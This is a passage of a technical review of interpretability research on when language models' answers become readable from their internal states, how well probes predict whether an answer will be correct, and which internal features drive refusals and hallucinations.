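The researchers also estimated how likely a sampled response is to avoid every token that would sharply change the outcome. If the risk at position $t$ is $h_t$, the chance of getting through the whole response is

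$$S = \prod_t (1 - h_t)$$

Even a 1% risk of a fork at each token leaves only a 22% chance that a 150-token response has none. The average chance of avoiding a fork was between 13% and 33% across the seven tasks, which suggests that most sampled responses pass at least one.

These averages may be too low. Thirty continuations give only a rough estimate of a distribution. Bigelow and colleagues also weighted each continuation by its probability, even though sampling already favours probable ones, so a few continuations could dominate the estimate. Some apparent forks may therefore be noise. The method also takes a lot of computation, about a million tokens per response, and they applied it to only one model.

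They suggest that unexpected forks are a sign that models don't plan their final answers. That conclusion is reasonable for responses that fork. Before token 34, the network could have contained at most the odds of each actress, and the choice of "Mia" then became part of the text, like the secret word in a Hangman player's notes. But the conclusion doesn't apply to responses in which every likely token leads to the same answer.

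### When the odds stop changing

A cheaper method is to calculate how likely each answer would be if the model gave it immediately. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, do this for yes-or-no questions. At each position they add up the probabilities of the listed wordings of "yes", do the same for "no", and take the difference of the logarithms:

$$\delta_t = \ln \sum_{y \,\in\, \text{yes}} p(y \mid x_{\le t}) \;-\; \ln \sum_{y \,\in\, \text{no}} p(y \mid x_{\le t})$$

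Suppose the wordings of "yes" have a total probability of 0.08 and those of "no" have 0.01. Then $\delta$ is ln 8, or 2.08, and "yes" has 89% of the probability that the two answers share. Finite-answer commitment begins at the first position where $\delta$ favors the eventual answer by at least 2 (about 88% of the shared probability) and that answer never falls behind afterward. The lead is the number of tokens between that position and the one where a program can read the answer in the text.

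Qwen3-4B filled in short forms under greedy decoding. For the question of whether the sum of four numbers is even, the form had lines for two partial sums, the total, the words "even" or "odd", and a verdict of yes or no. One variant changed the wording of the form and another changed the verdict to "affirmative" or "negative". In the last task, the model had to decide whether one sum was larger than another. The final column comes from a second run with stricter formatting:

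| Task | Verdict appears at token | Mean lead | Mean lead, stricter run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Even or odd | 43 | 17.4 | 3.5 |
| Even or odd, reworded form | 54 | 19.7 | 4.7 |
| Even or odd, "affirmative" or "negative" | 41 | 17.2 | 4.2 |
| Larger sum | 37 | 31.1 | 13.7 |

The measure follows the model's eventual answer, whether or not that answer is correct. In the main run, Qwen3-4B got 10 of the 64 comparisons of sums wrong. In 8 of those 10, it had committed to the wrong answer an average of 18.6 tokens before giving it.

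If a greedy run is stopped partway and the model continues from the same text, it will always reach the same answer, even when stopped at the first token, because greedy decoding has no random step. Replaying a greedy run this way therefore can't show when the answer settled.

The lead has a milder version of the same problem. Only positions before the verdict can count as the start of commitment, so every lead is positive by definition and only its length is informative. The median leads for the even-or-odd tasks were only 9 or 10 tokens, and the form makes the model write "even" or "odd" just before the verdict. By a rough count, the model finishes writing the total about ten tokens before the verdict, and the total already determines the answer.

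Early in those responses, a large $\delta$ did not predict the verdict. Zhang, Chen and colleagues tried a rule that stops as soon as one answer is ahead by 2 and hasn't just changed. On the even-or-odd tasks, it stopped almost immediately and predicted the verdict only 51% to 52% of the time. On the comparison of sums, it predicted correctly 95% of the time. A rough impression of the numbers is often enough to tell which sum is larger, but not whether a total is even.

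Steering moved $\delta$ in the intended direction by only 0.12 on average, compared with a typical margin of 2.6, and didn't change any final answers.

### Forcing an early answer

In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) cut off the model's reasoning after each sentence, added the marker that ends the reasoning and the first words of an answer, and let the model complete the answer. This gives a series of forced answers, starting with the one the model gives without any reasoning.

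For Qwen3-4B, the forced answer changed at some point in only 32% of queries, and the model wrote another 760 tokens on average after the last change. Those averages hide very large differences between tasks. The figures here leave out brief changes that soon reversed:

| Task | Queries where the answer changed | Tokens after the last change | Share of the reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematics with numeric answers | 77% | 1,193 | 52% |
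| Writing a search query | 37% | 107 | 45% |
| Multiple-choice questions | 33% | 867 | 43% |
| Choosing a tool | 1% | 856 | 57% |

The paper's title describes tool choice very well but numeric math rather badly. If brief changes are counted, the numeric answer changed in 81% of queries for Qwen3-4B and in about 90% for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B.

When Qwen3-4B's answers changed in mathematics or multiple choice, they settled earlier than random timing would predict, but not by a huge margin. If changes came at random points, on average half of the reasoning would come after a single change, and a third would come after the second of two changes. Qwen3-4B's answers changed about twice, and 52% of the reasoning in mathematics and 43% in multiple choice came after the last change.

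The text after the last change may also be useful, since the model may use it to check an answer that could have been wrong. A fairer test is to stop the model early without knowing in advance where the last change will be. Datta and colleagues trained a probe to recognise when the current forced answer matched the final one. Stopping the model when the probe detected a match saved about 500 tokens per query and reduced accuracy by less than 2%. In mathematics, saving 1,000 tokens reduced accuracy by about 4%.

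Even finished reasoning doesn't always determine the answer. *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (2025) describes a model that was asked who founded a band called the Red Hot Peppers. The model concluded in its reasoning that it was Freddie Keppard, but it answered Fred Hager.

### Recalled answers and calculated answers

*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared forced answers with two other ways of finding the model's answer partway through its reasoning. The first was a probe on the model's internal states, and the second was a monitor, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which read the reasoning so far and reported which answer, if any, the reasoning had indicated. The paper mainly studied two large open models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B.

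On a corrected version of MMLU, the probe and the forced answers predicted the final answer well from the start of the reasoning, long before the monitor could. On the harder science questions in GPQA Diamond, all three methods started near chance and improved gradually. The contrast was sharp for DeepSeek-R1 and weaker for GPT-OSS.

Boppana and colleagues call the reasoning on the easier questions performative, because it reads as if the model were still working out an answer that its internal state already favours. For example, when asked what "New World Order" meant, DeepSeek-R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. The probe had given the eventual answer a probability of more than 90% from the start.

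In 215 of 522 responses to MMLU questions, the probe's confidence was at least 90% throughout. Those responses contained less than half as many reconsiderations, reversals and sudden realisations per step as the others. Some of the hesitation in a model's reasoning therefore reflects real uncertainty. But these moments did not consistently come before or after the changes in the probe's forecast.

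"Performative" is a stronger word than the evidence supports. If an answer has a probability of 90%, checking the other options is sensible. But on most of these questions the check made little difference. Stopping DeepSeek-R1 once the probe reached 95% confidence saved 68% of the tokens on MMLU and kept 97% of the accuracy.

Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, concluded nearly the opposite, that models plan only a short way ahead. They trained probes for 12 tasks on Qwen3-32B and on a smaller model that they had trained to reason about those tasks. In one task, the model goes through a sequence and works out whether a certain digit appears an even or odd number of times. With one digit still to count, the probes did little better than guessing, scoring 0.51 where chance is 0.5. After the last digit, they scored 0.94 for Qwen3-32B and 0.97 for the smaller model.

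Xu and colleagues also found that the length of the reasoning was hard to predict on most tasks. The digit-counting task was an exception, but only because a longer sequence takes longer to count.

On common-sense questions and MMLU, Xu and colleagues found an early signal, but it was less accurate than the answers the model gave without reasoning. They describe it as a rough impression of the answer, not the result of a plan. They could still use it to decide when to skip the reasoning. If the probe was confident within the first five tokens, they had Qwen3-32B answer directly. This happened on 16% of the common-sense questions, 12% of the MMLU questions and none of the digit-counting questions. Accuracy fell by an average of only 0.03 percentage points across all tasks.

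Despite the studies' different conclusions, probes in both could read answers early when the question mainly required recall, and much later when it required several steps of work. The strength of the early signal differed, and model size may be one reason. Boppana and colleagues found that answers were readable earlier in the full DeepSeek-R1 than in smaller models trained to imitate it. The probes also differed. Xu and colleagues used the state at a single token, while Boppana and colleagues combined the states at all the tokens so far. Boppana and colleagues also tried simple linear probes on single tokens, but the results were near chance.

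### The final answer or the next word

A model often mentions several candidate answers in its reasoning before it settles on one. Just before it writes a candidate's name, its internal state must contain the information needed to produce that name. A probe trained to find the final answer might instead detect the candidate the model is about to write, and it would seem to work whenever that candidate was also the final answer.

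Han, Kim and Jeon published a control for this problem in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (November 2026). They used artificial logic puzzles with several candidate answers. They trained two probes of the same design on the same internal states, one to identify the candidate the model was about to name and the other to identify its final answer. They used the state one token before the model first named a candidate it would later reject, and only if the right answer hadn't appeared yet.

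In 353 correct responses from Qwen3.5-4B, the first probe identified the upcoming candidate with an accuracy of 0.966, while the second identified the final answer with an accuracy of only 0.221. Guessing would give 0.234 and 0.186. (The rate is higher for the upcoming candidate because it is never the right answer, which leaves one fewer to choose from.) With guessing subtracted, the gap is

$$(0.966 - 0.234) - (0.221 - 0.186) \approx 0.70$$

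Llama 3.1 8B showed the same pattern, with accuracies of 0.867 and 0.240.

The second probe could detect the right answer when Han and colleagues added an artificial signal for it to Qwen's states. The probe's accuracy rose to 0.975 with the signal at full strength and to 0.317 at a tenth of that, but it might still have missed a natural signal in a different form. They also found that a probe could identify the final answer before the model wrote it in its conclusion. Its accuracy was 0.18 at sixteen tokens before, 0.39 at four tokens before, and 0.86 at one token before.

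In another experiment, they replaced the model's state just before one candidate's name with its state from just before another's. The model then wrote the other name in 70% of cases, but its final answer changed in only 0.5%. The test was exploratory, but it suggests that the name the model is about to write and its final answer can be largely separate.

A second study in the same paper produced the reverse result. Here Han and colleagues used MMLU questions and the kind of probe that Boppana and colleagues had used:

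| | Logic puzzles | MMLU |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model | Qwen3.5-4B | Qwen3-8B |
| Where the probe was applied | One token before a rejected candidate's name | Wherever the next option letter within 64 tokens differed from the final answer |
| What the probe used | The state at one token | The states at all tokens so far |
| Upcoming candidate, accuracy above baseline | 0.73 | 0.23 |
| Final answer, accuracy above baseline | 0.04 | 0.63 |

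On MMLU, the probe predicted the model's final answer with an accuracy 0.40 above the baseline, even before the reasoning had mentioned any option. On the 102 questions that the model got wrong, the probe picked the model's answer 80% of the time and the correct answer 12% of the time. This makes it less likely that such probes succeed on easy questions just by detecting which option is correct.

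The choice of model can't fully explain the reversal, because Qwen3.5-4B, the model from the puzzles, also favoured the final answer on MMLU in an exploratory run. The positions probably matter, since a word that comes next is easier to predict than an option letter that may be 60 tokens away. The final answer is also an easier target because it stays the same throughout a response, while the upcoming letter keeps changing. Han and colleagues tried to separate these factors by testing both models on both tasks with one method, but the probes for the upcoming candidate didn't train properly on the puzzles.

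Differences between tasks are probably the main reason that findings about the final answer differ. Llama 3.1 8B got 17.8% of the puzzles right when it answered directly, which is no better than guessing, and 51% when it reasoned first. A probe can't find an answer the network hasn't computed yet. The other studies found similar contrasts between tasks with the model and method held fixed.

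## Whether internal states show that an answer will be right

A probe that finds "Sydney" in a network's state after the question about Australia's capital may correctly predict the model's answer, but that answer is wrong. To detect errors, researchers instead train probes to predict whether the answer is correct. These probes often score well, but it is much harder to tell what they detect. Correct answers tend to go together with easy questions and famous subjects, so a probe that recognised only those would also score well.

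### Three different targets

Studies describe their probes in similar terms, as detecting "truth" or what a model "knows", but they train them to predict different things:

- Whether a given statement is true. The experimenter writes "Sydney is the capital of Australia", and the probe reads the model's state at the end of the sentence.
- Whether the answer a model has just written is right. The probe reads the state after the model has written "Sydney".
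- Whether the answer a model is about to write will be right. The probe reads the state at the end of the question.

Success at one of these doesn't imply success at another. The weak model, which names Sydney in 15 runs out of 100, might represent the statement about Sydney as false every time. Once it has written "Sydney", it can process the question and answer together, so a probe might detect the mistake. But its state at the end of the question is the same in every run, so at most that state can encode that the model has an 85% chance of success. Most of the studies below avoid this problem by using greedy decoding.

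### A correctness probe in small numbers

Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, use about the simplest probe there is. They average the model's states over the questions it answered correctly, do the same for the questions it got wrong, and subtract:

$$w = \mu_{\text{right}} - \mu_{\text{wrong}}, \qquad \text{score}(h) = \frac{(h - \mu) \cdot w}{\lVert w \rVert}$$

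Here $h$ is the state at the end of a new question, $\mu$ is the midpoint between the two averages, and $\lVert w \rVert$ is the length of $w$.

Suppose a state has only two numbers, and the averages are (4, 5) for right answers and (1, 1) for wrong ones. Then $w$ is (3, 4), its length is 5, and the midpoint is (2.5, 3). If a new question has the state (3.5, 4), subtracting the midpoint gives (1, 1), so its score is (1 × 3 + 1 × 4)/5, or 1.4. A question with the state (2, 1) scores (−0.5 × 3 − 2 × 4)/5, or −1.9. The probe ranks the first question as more likely to be answered correctly. The scores aren't probabilities, so we can measure their AUROC but not their calibration.

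### Early probes for true statements

Most of the early work concerned given statements. In 2022, Burns and colleagues proposed a method that needs no labels. A statement and its negation can't both be true, so a probe for truth should give them probabilities $p^+$ and $p^-$ that add up to 1, with one of the two close to 0. The method searches for the probe with the lowest average penalty over many such pairs:

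$$(p^+ + p^- - 1)^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2$$

Assigning probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 to the two statements in a pair gives a penalty of 0.01, while assigning 0.5 to both gives 0.25. But properties other than truth can also belong to exactly one statement in each pair, so a probe that detects what most people believe could have an equally low penalty.

Azaria and Mitchell (2023) used labels instead, training a small neural network on true and false statements about cities, animals and other topics. Marks and Tegmark (2023) argued that a linear probe is enough and that the same direction works for different kinds of statement. Orgad and colleagues (2024) studied answers that models had just written. They found the strongest signal at the tokens of the answer itself, but their probes generalized only to tasks that needed similar skills.

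Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) tried Azaria and Mitchell's method on negated versions of the statements used in training, and the probes failed. A probe that detects truth should be able to classify "Paris is not the capital of France" after being trained on "Paris is the capital of France".

Such a failure may occur because the probe learned the wrong thing, or because the model's state no longer distinguishes true from false once the wording changes. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, separated these causes by training fresh probes on the reworded statements, using ten models from four families. For Llama 3.1 8B, the AUROC on Azaria and Mitchell's original statements was at least 0.96, and a fresh neural-network probe did just as well on negated statements. This partly answers Levinstein and Herrmann, since the information was still there and the old probe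 had failed to detect it.

Other changes did more damage. Even newly trained probes did worse when the text had typos, stray punctuation or unusual word order ("Much to learn, you still have"), or was translated into French or Spanish. For all of these changes except translation, performance fell further as the model assigned the text a lower probability. The largest model, Llama 3.1 70B, was the most sensitive to these changes.

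Haller and colleagues conclude that the models' knowledge is shallow and tied to familiar wording. That may be too strong, because part of the decline could have a simpler cause. Misspelled names are harder for anyone to recognise, and machine translation can change what a sentence means. But the results do show that a probe's high score on tidy textbook sentences is a poor guide to its performance on ordinary text.

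Probes can also fail when a model is playing a character. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) collected 8,916 responses from three models playing characters with false beliefs, such as a conspiracy theorist. They tested eight published probes on these responses, and many failed, particularly when the right and wrong answers came from the same character.

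### Predicting success from the question alone

Kadavath and colleagues trained a whole language model to estimate, from the question, the probability that it knows the answer. This estimate, P(IK), predicted whether the model would answer correctly. Later studies left the model unchanged and trained only a probe on its internal states.

Gottesman and Geva (2024), in *Estimating Knowledge in Large Language Models Without Generating a Single Token*, tested whether accuracy can be predicted before the model sees a question. They gave six older open models, from GPT-2 XL to Vicuna 13B, a phrase such as "This document describes Napoleon" and read the internal state at the end of the name. From this state, their probe, KEEN, predicts what share of questions about the subject the model will answer correctly. The data covered 3,472 subjects with about five questions each, and KEEN was tested on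 subjects it had not been trained on. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.58 to 0.68 with the models' real accuracy, compared with 0.25 to 0.32 for the number of views of the subject's Wikipedia page.

That comparison somewhat overstates KEEN's advantage over page views. Page views are extremely uneven, so a few very famous subjects can dominate a correlation. In a second task, predicting how many claims in a generated biography would be correct, putting page views on a logarithmic scale raised their correlation from 0.37 to 0.65 for Vicuna, almost equal to KEEN's 0.66. KEEN stayed ahead in every other case.

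KEEN scores also change with what a model learns. When Gottesman and Geva trained Llama 2 on Wikipedia articles about certain subjects, the scores for those subjects rose, while scores for others tended to fall. But KEEN gives only one score per subject, so it can't predict which questions about George Washington a model will get wrong.

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues predicted individual answers. They trained their probe on trivia questions for six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, then tested it on other kinds of question without retraining. They compared it with a predictor that had only a numerical summary of the question's text, produced by a separate OpenAI model, and with the percentage confidence each model stated when asked. These are AUROC scores, averaged over the six models:

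| Test questions | Text only | Stated confidence | Probe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trivia, as in training | 0.81 | 0.57 | 0.78 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.75 |
| Which country a city is in | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.84 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.44 | 0.61 | 0.83 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.66 |
| School mathematics problems (GSM8K) | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.56 |

On trivia, the text-only predictor was slightly better than the probe for five of the six models, so a high probe score there is no evidence that the network contains information about its own success beyond what can be inferred from the question. The transfer results are more convincing. The text-only predictor had presumably learned which trivia topics the models were good at, which helped little with cities or sums, while the probe had learned something more general.

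One possibility is that the scores reflect familiarity with the subject. For Mistral 7B, the highest-scoring correct birth years were those of Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein. One of the highest-scoring errors was the birth year of A. A. Milne, a well-known author, which the model got wrong by ten years. Responses such as "I don't know" scored lowest.

The probe failed on school mathematics, but probes trained on those problems did reasonably well on new ones of the same kind, which suggests that the models' states contained something useful there. Cohen, Fahn and de Melo (2025), in *Pretrained LLMs Learn Multiple Types of Uncertainty*, found the same pattern with correctness probes trained on 16 datasets. Most did little better than chance on the other datasets, and the exceptions were mainly within a subject. For example, probes trained on any of three sets of mathematics problems also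 worked on the other two.

Cohen and colleagues also note that the probes' directions were nearly at right angles to each other, and infer that models have several separate kinds of uncertainty. The angles are weak evidence for this, because very different directions can have the same effect. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) found three directions 50 to 81 degrees apart that all made Qwen3-1.7B open its response with a refusal phrase. The failures to transfer are better evidence for separate kinds of uncertainty.

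Two studies looked at mathematics in more detail. Afzal, Chechik and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing Before Saying*, asked whether a chain of thought would lead to the right answer, and read the state before the model had written any of it. They chose the questions so that half the answers were right, which makes guessing 50% accurate. Their text-only baseline was BERT, a small language model from 2018 that they trained on the same task:

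| Problems | Llama 3.1 8B, probe | Llama 3.1 8B, text only | Mistral 7B, probe | Mistral 7B, text only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Algebra (AQuA) | 60.0% | 53.5% | 64.7% | 60.1% |
| Mathematical olympiads | 76.4% | 69.1% | 71.8% | 68.8% |
| Chinese school exercises | 69.1% | 66.2% | 67.1% | 65.5% |

The probe did better in all six cases, but only by 1.6 to 7.3 points. With 1,000 test questions, each figure has a sampling error of about 1.5 points, so the smallest gaps could be due to chance. Even BERT could predict from the text most of what the probe predicted about olympiad problems, and a stronger text model might narrow the gap further.

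Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, found larger gaps. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B under greedy decoding, their probe had an AUROC of 0.84, compared with 0.64 for a predictor based on the words in the question. But for the general-purpose Qwen2.5-1.5B, question length alone scored 0.73, better than the linear probe's 0.68.

They also varied how long OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B reasoned before answering. From the lowest setting to the highest, the model's accuracy rose from 86.6% to 92.0%, while the linear probe's AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.64. The drop in AUROC makes sense if the outcome depends on reasoning that the model hasn't written yet. That doesn't fully explain the drop, though, because a more flexible neural-network probe still scored 0.76 at the highest setting.

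*LLM Microscope* (Liu, Jain and colleagues, 2025) reports that classifiers trained on internal states predict whether an answer is correct with about 75% accuracy. That figure can be misleading unless it is compared with the score from always making the same prediction. On trivia questions, the classifier for Gemma 2 9B was right 78.5% of the time, but always predicting "right" would have scored 73.5%, because Gemma answered most of the questions correctly. The classifier for Qwen 2.5 7B was right 78.2% of the time, against a baseline of only 56.7%. For Llama 3 8B, asking the model how confident it was in its answer predicted correctness better than the classifier did (78.9% against 75.9%). The classifiers used the state at the first token of the response, when the model may already have begun its answer.

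Measures of confidence can be hard to beat in other settings too. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026) studies six code-writing diffusion models, which refine a whole draft instead of adding one token at a time. It reports that probes could read information about correctness from all six models, but had no consistent advantage over measures of confidence.

### Easy questions

A probe that recognises easy questions can still be useful. Lugoloobi and colleagues used their probes to decide which of several models should get each mathematics problem, and matched the accuracy of the best single model at up to 70% lower cost. But recognising an easy question doesn't require any information about the particular answer. To show that a probe detects more than this, researchers need comparisons in which easiness can't help:

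- The probe should beat a predictor that has only the text of the question.
- It should predict this model's successes better than a measure of how hard the question is for people or for other models.
- It should separate right from wrong answers about equally familiar subjects.
- It should separate a right answer from a wrong answer to the same question.

*LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are* (2025) reports that probes on a model's internal states could predict how hard people find competition mathematics problems, with a rank correlation of up to 0.88. Lugoloobi and colleagues trained probes on the same states to predict either human difficulty or the model's own success rate. The probes predicted human difficulty much better, with a correlation of 0.83 to 0.87, compared with 0.40 to 0.64 for the model's success rate. A signal that correlates with correctness may therefore reflect how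 hard people find a problem rather than how likely the model is to solve it.

But the probes detected more than how hard a problem is for humans. For GPT-OSS-20B, a probe trained on the model's own results predicted its failures better than human difficulty ratings did, at every length of reasoning. This is decent evidence that the probe detected something specific to the model, but it doesn't rule out features that make a problem hard for language models in general. Kadavath and colleagues' comparison of two models suggested that such features were a large part of P(IK).

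The mix of questions in a test can produce a high score by itself. David (2025), in *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models*, trained probes on the state after only four tokens of reasoning. The AUROC was 0.84, which David interprets as an early internal assessment of success. Half of the 1,500 problems were easy and half were hard, and Qwen3-8B solved 85.1% of the easy ones and 32.1% of the hard ones. So about 73% of its right answers were to easy problems, and 82% of its wrong answers were to hard ones. Someone who knew only which half each problem came from would have an AUROC of

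$$0.73 \times 0.82 + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(0.73 \times 0.18 + 0.27 \times 0.82) \approx 0.77$$

The probe scored 0.77 within the easy half of the problems and 0.72 within the hard half, so it detected more than the easy-or-hard label. But difficulty still varied within each half, and the probe may have detected that. The responses also stopped at 512 tokens, so some answers counted as wrong may just have been unfinished.

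Kazei made the most thorough comparison between a probe and predictions based on the question's text. Many tests mix well-known facts with events after the model's training data ends, so a mention of 2025 in a question is almost enough to tell that the model can't know the answer. Kazei therefore added obscure older facts, such as the winner of the 1968 Academy Award for Best Actor, to a set of 784 questions. The probe had to beat the best of four predictors based on the words, length, topic and expected difficulty of each question.

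For Qwen3-1.7B, a predictor using the model's internal state was about as accurate as the best text-based predictor. It was 2.4 percentage points more accurate across all the questions and 2.5 points less accurate on the obscure ones, but both differences are within the noise.

Llama 3.2 3B's internal state added 24.9 points on PopQA, compared with 4.4 for Qwen3-1.7B and 5.8 for the larger Qwen3-4B. It added about 21 points on trivia. When Kazei moved Llama's probe between datasets without retraining it, the probe kept 81% of its advantage over always guessing the more common outcome.

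Model size can't explain this, since Qwen3-4B is larger than the Llama model. Kazei suggests that post-training is the cause. Meta's report on Llama 3 describes training the model to refuse questions that it would otherwise answer confidently and wrongly, and the reports on Qwen3 and Gemma describe nothing similar. This explanation is plausible but untested. If it is right, how much a network's state reveals about its errors depends partly on what its developer trained it to do, and findings from one family of models may be weak evidence about another.

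Kazei also tried steering Qwen3-1.7B along its correctness direction. A few borderline answers changed, but steering toward correctness had about the same effect as steering away from it. The direction therefore seems to indicate that an answer will be right without being something the model uses to produce right answers. This isn't too surprising, because adding a single direction can't give the model a fact it lacks.

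### Familiar subjects and wrong answers

A text-based predictor can't easily measure how familiar a name is to a particular model. A probe could, because Ferrando and colleagues have found features in Gemma 2 that respond to names the model recognises. To rule out that a probe is detecting only familiarity, researchers can test it on errors about subjects the model knows well.

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) did this with Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* One of their examples is the unfinished sentence "Barack Obama was born in the city of". The right answer is Honolulu, but a model may answer "Chicago", which often appears with Obama in its training text. For an obscure person such as Brenda Johnston, the model has no such association and may name any plausible city.

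To sort the errors, they stopped the network from using the subject's name by blocking attention to it, and measured how much the probabilities of the next token changed. If the change was larger than the average for correct answers, they classed the error as associated with the subject, and otherwise as unassociated. They then trained separate detectors to tell each kind of error from correct answers. These are the AUROC scores for Llama:

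| Detector | Unassociated errors | Associated errors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Probe on the state at the last token | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Probe on the state at the subject's name | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Wikipedia page views of the subject | 0.87 | 0.48 |

Cheang and colleagues conclude that internal states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something it has learned about the subject, whether or not the result is true. Consistent with this, page views did nearly as well as the probes on unassociated errors.

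Some of the similarity comes from the method, which defines associated errors as those that depend on the subject's name at least as strongly as a typical correct answer does. Cheang and colleagues acknowledge this for the attention measurements, and note that disturbing other parts of the computation produced the same pattern. A score of 0.69 is also clearly better than chance, so the state contains some information about associated errors, but not enough to rely on.

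This weakness would barely show in an ordinary test, because associated errors made up only 16% of Llama's errors in these data. A single probe that scored 0.69 on associated errors and 0.93 on the other kind would have an overall AUROC of 0.16 × 0.69 + 0.84 × 0.93, or 0.89. But for the most popular subjects, about 29% of the errors were associated. People probably ask more about those subjects, so a detector could do noticeably worse in use than in testing.

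### Two answers to the same question

Suppose a model answers the same question correctly in one run and incorrectly in another. A probe that tells the two runs apart must be detecting something other than the question's difficulty or its subject's fame, since those are the same in both. This test works only after the model has started writing and the two texts differ.

Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, studied Ouro-RLTT, a 2.6-billion-parameter model that runs its 48 layers four times for every token. The questions were artificial logic puzzles whose answers were "true", "false" or "unknown".

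In earlier versions of the study, Kirin used a probe to read the model's states up to the line that gives the final answer, and described the result as a prediction made before the answer. An audit then showed that 56% of the responses had already stated the correct conclusion by that line, so the probe's result could have reflected an answer the model had just written. For the new version, Kirin used only the first 48 tokens of reasoning and excluded responses in which an automatic check found an answer by that point.

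Under these conditions, the probe predicted whether the eventual answer would be right with an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for the probabilities of the tokens the model had written. This comparison did not control for how difficult each question was. On a second set of 1,164 harder puzzles, Kirin added simple facts about each question, such as its length and the number of steps in the proof, to the token probabilities. This new baseline scored 0.681 and the probe scored 0.683. Combining them gave 0.734, a gain too small to rule out chance.

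The probe did better when comparing answers to the same puzzle. In 73 pairs of a right and a wrong answer, it scored the right one higher 74% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of 64% to 83%. Both answers in a pair were to the same puzzle, so the probe detected more than the puzzle's difficulty.

A simple classifier based on the words in the question and the same 48 tokens did as well as the probe, choosing the right answer in 75% of the pairs, so whatever the probe detected was also visible in the text. The probe's success also seems to depend on timing. In most pairs, the model reached the wrong answer sooner, and nearly all of the probe's success came from those pairs. In the others, the probe was right only 52% of the time. One explanation is that the model reaches an answer too quickly in some responses, and that this shows early in both the wording and the network's internal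 state.

Kirin couldn't establish the same effect in two other tests. The probe identified the right answer in 53% of pairs on school mathematics problems, and in 57% on another version of the Ouro model. Both results are consistent with chance, but the samples were too small to rule out a modest effect.

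## Why models give wrong answers they could have avoided

Some errors are unavoidable because the network can't supply a fact, such as a minor poet's birthplace, that its training text never mentioned. Other errors look avoidable. The network may contain a signal that it lacks the fact, like those that correctness probes detect, and the model may answer anyway instead of declining. Or the network may contain the right answer while the model writes a different one.

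Decent evidence supports both. But "contains the right answer" can mean several things, and some of the experiments support weaker claims than the papers' titles suggest.

### Features for familiar and unfamiliar names

A model needs some way to tell unknown names from known ones before it can decline a question about an unknown person. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for such a mechanism in two sizes of Google's Gemma 2. They asked the models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a subject as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong.

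They then used a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network similar in purpose to the one in the rhyming study, to break down the model's state at the end of each name into features. For each feature they calculated

$$s = f_{\text{known}} - f_{\text{unknown}}$$

where $f$ is the share of known or unknown names on which the feature is active. A feature that is active on 90% of known names and 5% of unknown ones scores 0.85. Some features scored well on all four kinds of subject, mostly in the middle layers. One responds to LeBron James and to the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine". Another, which does the opposite job, responds to a made-up player called Wilson Brown, to "Turquoise Submarine" and to the misspelling "Michael Joordan".

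To test whether these features affect a model's behavior, the researchers asked the chat version of Gemma 2 2B 100 questions about unknown subjects. Normally it declined some and made up answers to others. When they strengthened the unknown-name feature, it declined nearly all of them, and it also declined a question about a famous basketball player. When they removed that feature's direction from the model's weights, it declined far less often. Strengthening the known-name feature reduced refusals only slightly overall, but it made the model invent an answer about Wilson Brown, whom it had previously declined to discuss.

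The strengthening experiments used changes about twice the size of the state itself, and the effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. Removing the direction is better evidence of how the model normally works, because it doesn't push the network into an unusual state in the same way. The features came from the base version of Gemma but influenced refusals in the chat version, so post-training seems to have built on a distinction that was already there.

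Part of the effect comes from changes in attention. In the later layers, certain attention heads (the units that carry out the attention step) move facts about a subject from its name to the end of the question. These heads attend less to unknown names. Strengthening the unknown-name feature made them attend less even to a known name, which presumably kept some of the facts from reaching the end of the question.

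### When a familiar name switches off a refusal

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which declines to answer by default. A group of "can't answer" features is active at the start of any chat response, and features for familiar people and topics suppress them. Claude therefore answers "Basketball" when a user asks which sport Michael Jordan plays, but apologises that it has no reliable information when asked about Michael Batkin, an unfamiliar name.

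When the researchers activated the "known answer" features during the question about Batkin, Claude answered that he plays chess. Weakening those features during the question about Jordan sometimes produced odd, uncertain replies such as "Hypothetical". So the features influence whether Claude answers. But the researchers had to change the features by much more than their normal activity, and activating the unknown-name features wasn't enough to make Claude decline the question about Jordan, so the mechanism they found is probably only part of the full one.

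It also suggests how a hallucination can arise without any intervention. When asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude gave the title of a famous paper he did not write. The features for a known name and a known answer were active, though more weakly than for Michael Jordan. When the researchers suppressed these features strongly enough, the "can't answer" features became more active and Claude declined to answer.

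Recognising Karpathy's name was enough to prevent a refusal, but the question required a particular fact about him. A mechanism that relies on name recognition works well for obscure people, because the model has learned almost nothing about them. It works badly for moderately famous people, since the model may recognise the name without having learned the fact in question. Cheang and colleagues' probes had much the same weakness.

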